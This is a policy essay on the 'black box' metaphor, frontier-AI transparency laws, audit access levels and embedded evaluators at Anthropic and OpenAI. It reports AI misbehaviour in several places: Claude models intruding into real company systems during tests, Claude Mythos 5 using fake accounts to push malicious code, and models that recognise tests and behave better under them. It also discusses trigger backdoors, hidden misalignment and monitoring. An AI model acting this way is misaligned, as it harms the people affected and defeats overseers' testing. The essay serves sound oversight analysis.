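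The worst errors overstated how much researchers understood. Andreessen Horowitz used the claim that the box was open to argue that legislators had less to worry about. In October, Gao Yunyi (2026) wrote an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone under a headline claiming that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. That percentage comes from one layer of a retrained image network, whereas the essay's estimate for a language model is about 90% and much less certain. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, presented the essay as arguing that people can precisely map how AI models "think". The metaphor may have contributed to these errors, because a box is either open or shut, which makes it hard to describe partial understanding, such as understanding a quarter of the prompts or most of the neurons.

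If an idea held back research, superposition is a better candidate than the black box. By Cammarata's account, specialists came to picture a network as a tangled knot and decided that studying neurons directly was pointless, so for several years many of them studied autoencoders instead. A result Anthropic reported in June 2022 had hinted that this was unnecessary, because changing a network's activation function increased the share of neurons that seemed to match concepts people understand. But the low scores of 2023 gave researchers a sound reason to prefer autoencoders, whether or not they pictured a knot.

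### Money and people

The phrase "black box" probably helped to attract funding for some of this work. Contrary Research, which analyses private companies for investors, introduced Goodfire as a response to "the black box problem plaguing modern AI systems". It applied the term broadly. One of its examples was a factual error by Google's Bard chatbot in early 2023, which preceded a $100 billion fall in the company's market value. Google could have avoided the error by looking up the answer. An investor who thought "black box" covered every kind of AI error would overestimate how many failures interpretability research could prevent.

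Anthropic used the phrase for publicity as well. Its 2024 announcement of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet began, "We mostly treat AI models as a black box". The research grew out of other comparisons. *Zoom In* likened the study of neurons to the invention of the microscope, and Olah later compared a network to a compiled program that someone has to decipher without the source code. There is little evidence that the black box metaphor drew the first researchers to the subject, and they had started years before Goodfire existed.

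By late 2026, research that studies networks from inside had attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

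## 2023 to 2026: testing, disclosure and access for the most capable models

Nobody can yet understand a large language model's weights well enough to certify it, but legislators have still written rules for the most capable models. These rules mostly require developers to test the models, describe their safety plans and report accidents, and rarely require them to explain the models' behavior.

One reason is that these models have no fixed use. A credit-scoring program makes one kind of decision about one person at a time, so a refused applicant can ask for a reason. The model behind a chatbot may draft a wedding speech in one conversation and look for security flaws in the next. Legislators also worried about harms such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, and an explanation addressed to one person would do little to prevent either.

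### Four answers to opacity

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information about it to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

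The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and normally have outside evaluators test the model. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the signatory must report it within five days.

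California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies most strictly to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. For each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and how far outsiders took part in it. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The incidents they must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

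New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and it is due to apply from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments dropped that ban.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a policy document that puts no duties on companies. It comes closest to the traditional black box complaint, because it says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output and that this makes models hard to use in defence. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, which had run the explainable AI programme.

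| | AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Required for models with systemic risk | No set tests; developers publish their methods and a summary of results | Much as in California | Government testing for security risks |
| Published safety plan | Summary, where needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes, to the AI Office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | No duty on developers |
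| Interpretability research | Not required | Not required | Not required | Recommended, with public funding |
| What "transparency" mainly concerns | The model | The developer | The developer | The model |

None of these texts gives anyone a right to learn the reasons for a single decision, a concern of both privacy law and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. A developer could comply fully with California's law, whose full title includes the word "transparency", without understanding anything about its model's weights.

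The weakness of the two state laws is that the state judges developers against plans they write themselves, and a vague plan is easy to follow. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. Only the AI Act lets a regulator examine a model for itself. Under Article 92, the European Commission can, in certain circumstances, demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

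### Why passing the tests is not enough

Most tests of these models examine only their outputs. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n tests that an auditor draws at random from ordinary use is (1 − p)^n. That chance is still 5% when p is about 3/n, so a model that passes 10,000 tests could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would fail in about 3,000 of them.

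Random tests are even less likely to find behaviour that depends on a trigger. If someone has tampered with a model's training so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a certain eight-letter string, there are about 209 billion strings to try. Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine could give the same results, and this applies here too.

Even a developer with complete records can miss rare events. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real companies' computers during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent found these three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts,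 and a fourth incident came to light in August while staff were gathering material for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, though it depends partly on a Claude model's judgment of other Claude models. An outsider who could only query Claude could not have searched those records.

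Test results are harder to interpret when a model detects that it is being tested. Suppose two models never misbehave when they detect a test, but misbehave in 20% of cases otherwise. The older model detects a test in half of the auditor's scenarios, so it misbehaves in 10% of them. The newer one detects a test in 95%, so it misbehaves in 1%. The auditor measures a tenfold improvement, but the two models misbehave equally often in real use if neither mistakes it for a test.

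During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

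An auditor could look for written signs that a model suspects it is being tested, but a model may suspect this without writing it, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who can alter the network's internal activity, and not only ask the model questions, can also suppress the activity associated with suspicion and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

### The argument for deeper access

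The most thorough case for giving auditors this kind of access came from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing, and counted permission to retrain the model as part of white-box access. Grey-box access gives an auditor some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. They also added two terms of their own:

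- De facto white-box access: run any analysis on the weights and internal activity, without being able to copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box access: see the training data, code, documentation, internal test results and plans for using the model.

White-box access makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate the slopes that saliency maps use to see which small changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a failure, while an auditor limited to queries has to guess. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 were designed on an open model and then tried on the closed one.

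Retraining can reveal abilities that a model has kept but does not show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but retraining on a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. An auditor who retrains a model learns what a thief could do with its weights. White-box access also lets an auditor study a model apart from the filters around it, which a thief would not have to use. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a tester outside the company can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

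Casper and colleagues' argument about interpretability was weaker. They imagined an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could determine from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence against flattery. But a capable model needs to keep track of what users say about themselves, so a classifier would nearly always succeed. The auditor would then know only that the model had the information, and would still have to find out whether the model used it to flatter people.

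The case for outside-the-box access is stronger because it doesn't depend on unsolved research. Outsiders who examined widely used training sets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records of training can reveal shortcuts, and internal test results show how a company responded when it found a problem.

Companies object that auditors might leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work on the company's premises, or remotely with de facto white-box access. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under strict rules. In 2021 Google had told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than inspecting its source code. Both sides had an interest in the question, since Google develops AI systems and three contributors to Casper and colleagues' paper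 worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the model. Queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk of leaks. This is compatible with the view that some audits need more access. ProPublica exposed the unequal error rates of COMPAS without seeing the formula, by comparing its scores with public records of later charges, whereas Anthropic found Claude's intrusions by searching its own internal records. For the most capable models, such internal records and permission to retrain the model are probably more useful to auditors today than access to the weights for interpretation, because researchers can still interpret little of what they see.

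### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late or too narrow. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. A breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, involved OpenAI's agents and arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

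METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* set a partial precedent, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Companies went further after a summer of incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

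Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is too favorable, because Anthropic can end the arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors.

Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would offer employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected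 details of all four.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings; Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model design |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and later its monitoring | Its own findings; OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |
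| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | A report on released models only; OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
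| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Some findings as the work goes on; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that OpenAI's programme fell far short of its promise. The terms support this criticism. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff get six weeks of access, and OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. They will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish anything about it. A company's internal models can be its most capable, so this rule may keep the public from learning about the models that matter most. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

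Apollo's team of six has four months. It can see training data and intermediate versions of models, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. Mowshowitz compared it to contract work and cited a price of over $5 billion for the acquisition OpenAI had considered.

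Still, these evaluators have obtained much of what Casper and colleagues wanted, without a law requiring it. METR also negotiated the right to say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's deletions were justified, and Apollo and Transluce negotiated the right to explain how OpenAI's deletions affected their conclusions. These rights matter because readers who know that an assessor did not get records it asked for can give its verdict less weight.

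In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that talk of verification was premature because companies' safety claims are too vague for anybody to confirm or refute. She wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and competitors can copy practices that work. Published evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. This matters when a company chooses its own evaluators and can decline to invite them back.

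### What a judgment of "low risk" rested on

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what such a verdict can be worth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It supported this with a series of claims, of which three carry most of the weight:

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
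- Severe hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with the developer's) is very unlikely, judging by earlier models, the way Anthropic trained these ones, and its tests.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly for the first reason. They did not think that Anthropic's training or safeguards had established that the risk was low, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

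An argument based on a model's limited ability no longer applies when a more capable model arrives. The other two arguments could in principle still apply, but they depend on understanding a model's goals and detecting misbehavior, and METR found the evidence on both much weaker.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not do so or remove anything. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The missing information was about the company's own monitoring, and Anthropic withheld it for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of interpreting a neural network.

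In May, METR had similarly agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report but found its evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). The report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

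METR had far more access, including extensive non-public data, for the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Companies have little incentive to announce this about themselves, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the data.

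### Looking into the model or into the company

The black box metaphor was useful here because it came with a scale of access. A contract or statute can specify how much access an auditor gets, but it cannot settle whether anyone understands the model. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" used the software-testing terms to state which tests each level of access makes possible, and argued that an audit's results mean little unless readers know the level. The metaphor probably did not create the legal power to demand access. Negotiators had agreed the AI Act's main terms a month before the paper appeared, and regulators in banking and nuclear power had demanded access for decades without using the metaphor.

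The black box metaphor also leaves out how a company monitors its model and responds to warnings, so the debate needed another term, "outside-the-box access", to cover these matters. Someone with every weight of Claude Mythos 5 would have full white-box access and still not know whether Anthropic's monitors covered all of the model's uses, or what managers did after a warning.

The complaint that the black box metaphor draws attention to the insides of models and away from the companies that build them mostly does not fit the policies of this period. The two state laws regulate what developers plan, publish and report, and most of the assessors who arrived in autumn 2026 are studying training, testing and monitoring. Goodfire is the only one whose main task is to look inside models. The Action Plan fits the complaint better, because it recommended research into how models work but called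 for no disclosure from the companies. However, the administration that wrote it opposed most regulation of AI and would probably have left companies alone however it pictured neural networks.

The larger gap is that an assessor's findings often have no binding effect. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, and Transluce can send its full report to OpenAI's board committee, but neither can delay a release. California and New York require companies to publish their assessments but do not set a level of risk at which a company must stop. In the EU, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model, so an inspector's findings could lead to a decision the company does not control.
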